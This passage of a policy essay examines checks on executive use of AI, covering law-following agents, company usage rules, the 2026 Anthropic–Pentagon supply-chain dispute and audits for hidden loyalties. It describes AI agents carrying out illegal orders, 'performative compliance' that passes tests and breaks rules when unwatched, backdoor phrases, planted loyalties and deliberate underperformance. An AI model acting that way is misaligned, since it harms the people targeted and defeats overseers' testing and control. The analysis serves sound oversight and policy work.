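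A president could also capture the plan. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire any regulator who refused to block a particular company's training run. The Pentagon has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the government may use its models. A company that had spent billions of dollars preparing a training run would find it hard to refuse the president's other demands. A president could also abuse the power by letting a friendly company train a model that the law should have stopped. American courts rarely order an agency to enforce a law, so Congress would have to let someone else, such as a state attorney general, sue.

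Requiring a judge's approval would limit abuse, but it would also block some justified orders. Suppose a regulator tries to stop 100 training runs, 90 because they are dangerous and 10 to punish the company. A regulator acting alone stops all 100. If judges must approve each order, and they reject eight of the 10 abusive orders and nine of the 90 justified ones, the number of abusive stops falls from 10 to two, but nine dangerous runs go ahead. If a dangerous run does more harm than an abusive stop, requiring approval does more harm than good in this example.

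A better arrangement would let the regulator stop a run at once but make the order expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. An abusive order would then cost the company two weeks instead of a whole project, and the judge would have time to hear from both sides. Judges would still make mistakes, though probably fewer. The law could divide the power further:

- GAO or another body outside the executive tests the model and publishes as much as it safely can.
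- The regulator may act only on dangers that the statute lists, and must apply the same thresholds to every developer.
- Evaluators inside companies may not pass user data to other agencies or use their access to demand changes unrelated to safety.

These limits would not stop a president who also controlled the courts, but if a president violated one, a company or a journalist could point to the specific breach.

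### War and emergencies

Executives have good arguments for discretion in wartime. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles may have seconds to respond, which is too little time for a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some defensive systems from its special review for this reason. Schiff's bill also shows how a sensible limit can put the military at a disadvantage. The bill would forbid a drone that lost contact with its operators from selecting and attacking new targets. Enemies jam communications to cut that contact, so the rule could leave American drones unable to attack new targets where autonomy would be most useful.

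Statutes can also become outdated. A definition of autonomous weapons written in 2026 might be a poor fit for the weapons of 2030, and Congress can take years to amend a law. Commanders may need to keep some capabilities secret from an enemy, which limits what they can tell the public.

These arguments are much stronger for missile defense than for surveillance at home, where officials usually have time to ask a judge. Emergencies can also last for decades. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 to keep the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall.

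Courts have sometimes enforced limits on the executive in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned the mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who ignored a clear statutory limit on military AI would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one who ignored a Pentagon directive.

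Surveillance law already lets officials act quickly in an emergency and get review afterward. The US attorney general can approve emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent before a court does, but must apply to the court within seven days. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for police who use live facial recognition in public places. In urgent cases, they can start without permission from a court or independent authority if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. The Act exempts military and national security uses, so a government could escape the rule by passing off a police operation as national security.

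## Limits set by AI companies and built into AI systems

Most legal limits on an executive work only after someone notices a breach and takes it to an inspector, a committee or a judge. AI companies could also build systems that refuse to commit the breach. They already write rules for their models and customers, and in 2026 two of Anthropic's rules led to a court case between the company and the Pentagon.

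### AI henchmen

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues contrast two ways to design a loyal AI agent. A law-following AI works for its user but refuses to break the law, even when the user orders it to. An AI henchman treats the law only as a source of risk to its user. It would keep to the speed limit while carrying drugs, because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. It would commit a crime if doing so would help its user and nobody was likely to find out.

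*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a scenario set in 2032 in which a president who is behind in the polls orders a team of military AI agents to kill the other party's candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order. The paper also describes a more mundane risk, that AI agents at the tax agency could pick political opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to do so.

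Punishment deters human officials partly because they have something to lose. Suppose a president's aide would gain 10 points from an illegal audit and lose 40 if it were exposed, and the chance of exposure is 5 percent. The aide's expected loss is 2, so the aide orders the audit. The tax official who receives the order might gain 1 point of favor but has the same 5 percent chance of losing 100 points through a ruined career and prison. That official's expected loss is 5, so even a selfish official refuses. An AI henchman in the same job has no career or liberty to lose. It compares the aide's gain of 10 with the aide's expected loss of 2 and runs the audit.

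Punishing the people in charge still helps, but the threat is weaker in government than in business. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, the state often pays damages for those who don't, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, has called the threat of prosecuting subordinates a "very powerful check on executive branch officials." That check would be lost if AI systems carried out illegal orders in place of subordinates.

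Using AI systems in place of officials could also leave victims with nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who permanently damages a prisoner's eyesight by withholding his medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, but not an AI warden, because the law allows suits only against a "person." The state might be immune.

### What a law-following agent would do

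No current law imposes duties on AI agents, so strictly speaking they can't break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors," which have duties but not necessarily rights. They want agents to follow only some laws, and they leave the exact list open. They consider constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules against injuring people much more important than the ban on jaywalking.

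The agent would also need a way to handle cases where legality is unclear. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might act on a conclusion that no judge would accept. It could instead predict what a court would decide, though it would have to disregard improper ways of winning, such as hiding evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon. In hard cases it could ask a human lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risks, since people do so all the time and an agent that refused every doubtful request would be of little use.

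O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are most confident about requirements for government. Before using an AI agent in a sensitive role, an agency would have to show, through a test defined in advance, that the agent follows the law. They suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding. The requirement would cover agents that exercise the most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons, but perhaps not an agent that writes brochures for national parks. Congress could also declare official actions void if an untested agent took them, which would give the people affected a reason to check whether the agent had been tested.

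### An ordinary order and a disputed one

Suppose a supervisor at the tax agency tells an AI agent to pick the 500 returns with the largest gaps between declared income and bank records, and the agent does so. A White House aide then asks it to add a newspaper columnist to the list. The agent refuses, which requires no political judgment because a 1998 law clearly bans audit requests from the White House. If Congress extended tax officials' reporting duty to AI agents, the agent would also report the request to the inspector general.

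In a second, harder case, an immigration agency tells its AI agent to buy phone location data on everyone who attended a protest and match the phones to home addresses. Government lawyers argue that such a purchase needs no warrant, but the Supreme Court might disagree. Suppose the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that the Court would find the purchase unlawful. It would refuse if its designers had told it to refuse anything that is probably illegal, but it would buy the data if they had told it to refuse only when it is at least 90 percent sure that an order is illegal.

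The outcome therefore depends on the threshold, and officials who wanted the data would press for a high one. A better rule for doubtful orders would depend on how much harm the agent could undo. The agent could prepare the purchase but wait for a judge's approval before matching anyone's phone to a home. That would delay a routine investigation by a few days, but it could be too slow in an emergency.

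### Objections to law-following AI

**The law may be unjust.** O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that in an autocracy, agents that strictly follow the law could become efficient tools of repression. Even in a democracy, a government can entrench itself through valid statutes, as Turkey's did, and a law-following agent would help carry them out. Its main value against such a government is that leaders would have to change the law first, which usually requires votes and lets opponents see what they are doing.

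Strict obedience can cause problems in a healthy democracy too. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Automatic compliance could also apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. These are good reasons to limit the requirement to serious laws and government agents.

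**People disagree about what the law means.** Some judges stick to a statute's words and others give more weight to its purpose, so designers would have to choose a method of interpretation or let the AI agent choose. Judges would also gain power, because a single ruling could change the behavior of every agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having panels of randomly chosen judges decide such disputes, so that one judge's unusual views would matter less.

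**The executive branch writes its own legal opinions.** The president can interpret the law for the whole branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002 that office approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods, and it withdrew its main opinion two years later. An AI agent that had to accept the office's opinions would have treated these methods as legal during those two years.

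Congress could tell agents to treat these opinions as arguments to consider, not as binding. But a president might object that this interferes with the power to run the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good replies to that objection, though they worry that the Supreme Court has been receptive to broad claims of presidential power. They wrote a year before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and that case gave them more reason to worry.

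**An AI agent may not reliably follow the law, even if it has strong legal skills.** O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned a B at best on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. Making an agent apply that skill to its own conduct is harder. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* of "performative compliance," in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when oversight weakens. In experiments, models have already changed their behavior when they detected a test.

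Testing also has a statistical limit. If an agent handles 10,000 test orders without a failure, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. An agency that gives it a million orders a year could still see almost 300 failures. That calculation assumes that the test orders resemble real ones and that the agent can't tell them apart. A hidden backdoor, such as a secret phrase that turns off the agent's legal limits, could go undetected throughout the test.

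Hernandez Delgado proposes monitoring agents after deployment and restricting what they can do, in addition to testing them. This seems right, and it suggests treating a law-following agent as one safeguard among several. Wrongful refusals also matter because, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues point out, an autonomous weapon that mistakenly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the troops relying on it.

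**Developers might escape blame.** If an AI agent has legal duties, its developers could blame it when something goes wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to remain responsible for making sure their agents follow the law. Courts would need to enforce that responsibility, since an agent can't pay damages unless someone sets money aside for it.

### What the companies' own rules cover

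AI companies can limit what governments do with their systems through the principles they train a model to follow, the usage policies that customers accept, and individual contracts. Their published documents differ most on illegitimate concentrations of power.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to the "many hands" that a power grab has traditionally needed. It tells Claude never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and to refuse to help with less extreme attempts to gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether the people seeking power are using a fair process, remain accountable to courts and voters, and are acting openly.

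The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out mass surveillance and uses of AI that erode participation in civic life. Google's published principles are broader. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

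| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate power | The model should refuse to help | A 2018 charter opposes uses that unduly concentrate power | The 2025 principles don't address it |
| Surveillance | The usage policy restricts tracking people without their consent | The Model Spec rules out mass surveillance | The usage policy bars monitoring people without their consent |
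| Government and military use | The company can adjust its limits for selected agencies | National security uses need the company's approval | The 2025 principles no longer exclude weapons |

Anthropic's approach could stop some abuses that law-following AI would allow. A government might use a valid statute to remove independent election officials, and a model that considered accountability could refuse to help plan it. But the model would then be applying a private company's idea of legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law as a standard partly because elected legislatures, rather than companies, make it and courts can settle disputes about it.

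Company rules are also easy to change, as Google showed, and they may not apply to the models that matter most. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some models it trains for specialized uses don't fully fit the constitution. Usage policies depend heavily on customers' honesty. When the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce the policy, so it would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak.

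### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Most of the following chronology comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

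- **Fall 2025.** The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep the two prohibitions.
- **January 9, 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.
- **February 24.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or use a defense production law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.
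- **February 26.** Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- **February 27.** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.
- **March 3.** Hegseth formally made the designation, under two different statutes. The next day one of his deputies emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."
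- **March 9.** Anthropic sued in California over one statute and went to the federal appeals court in Washington over the other.

The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the appeals court declined to pause the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war.

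#### The government's case

The government argues that voters choose the president, who commands the military, and that nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth wrote that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Under this view, "all lawful uses" still leaves the military subject to limits set by Congress and the courts, whose members are chosen by the public or its representatives. If a company's leaders set stricter limits, voters who disagree can't remove those leaders.

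The Pentagon also worried that a commander under attack could not wait for Anthropic to grant an exception to one of its prohibitions. Emil Michael, one of the Pentagon's negotiators, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people relying on it.

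The government's third concern was trust. Outsiders can't fully inspect how a model reaches its answers. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer that disapproved of a mission could secretly train the next version of its model to perform badly at it. Most AI developers could do this, but the government argued that Anthropic's conduct in the dispute gave it particular reason to worry.

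#### The company's case

Anthropic answered that it wasn't trying to run military operations and had never objected to a particular one. It said its tests showed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address," so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. The purchase of protesters' location data falls into the kind of legal gap it meant.

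Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could buy elsewhere without labeling the company a security threat. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

#### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had backed away from its claim that the company could access Claude after the military installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model before using it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon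 remained free to choose another vendor.

Less than a month later, on September 25, the appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The case involved a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, so the decision didn't directly overturn Lin's ruling. But the majority rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

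On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show hostility or bad motives (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

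The democratic argument is a strong reason not to give a company a veto over the military, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining, because the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's influence by canceling the contract. The argument also depends on Congress, courts and voters being able to see what the military does with AI. Much of that work is secret, and the executive branch's lawyers usually decide first whether it is lawful.

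Anthropic's position also has a weakness. Its two narrow prohibitions may appeal to many people, but the freedom to set them would let another company refuse a use that most voters want, or offer favorable terms only to politicians it likes. This matters less when there are several good suppliers, because the government can turn to another one. If a single company were far ahead of the rest, its refusal would be close to a veto, and the government's argument would be much stronger. Congress could settle the dispute over the two uses by writing limits that apply to every supplier.

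### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several companies, mainly so that someone who plants a hidden loyalty at one company can't control all of it. How much this helps depends on whether the systems must agree before acting or can act alone. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of having planted a hidden loyalty, independently of the others. If systems from two suppliers must both approve every dangerous order, the chance that both are compromised is 0.25 percent. But if an agency uses five suppliers and lets each system act alone, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 23 percent.

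Having several suppliers also makes it easier for an executive to get around one company's refusal. If five companies each have an independent 80 percent chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance that all five refuse is 33 percent. Hegseth made a similar point at the February meeting, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns.

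OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement also ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater." Without independent access, outsiders can't easily tell which company was right about the safeguards.

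When a less restrictive supplier steps in, the first company's refusal can still cause delay and show the public what the government wanted. The refusing company loses the business and its chance to influence how the government uses AI. Other suppliers also see what can happen to a company that refuses. In the California case, trade groups for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. If the designation stands, a company that would have insisted on a limit may decide not to ask for one.

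### Auditing for hidden loyalties

An outside auditor checking whether a model secretly favors someone might search its training data, examine its internal workings, or give it thousands of matched requests that differ only in which politician would benefit. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Auditors with ordinary customer access might therefore miss a hidden loyalty, and a real conspirator would probably hide it better than the researchers did.

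Audits would also miss a system that is openly obedient. If a president orders an agency to buy AI agents that follow every presidential instruction, the auditor will find what the contract describes. Testing whether the agents refuse illegal orders would catch that problem, so an agency needs both checks. Auditors should examine the version the agency runs, because staff could change a model after it passes. Auditors should also report to a body outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office.

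Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the alignment techniques developers use to make models follow human values can also be used for censorship. The same kind of training that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. Chinese regulators reportedly require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

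Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They call for competing models and better audits, so that people can compare answers and check what developers have trained a model to do. A government that can require its AI agents to obey the law could also require them to avoid subjects that embarrass it, and might call both safety requirements. Auditors should therefore check which topics a model avoids as well as whose orders it follows.
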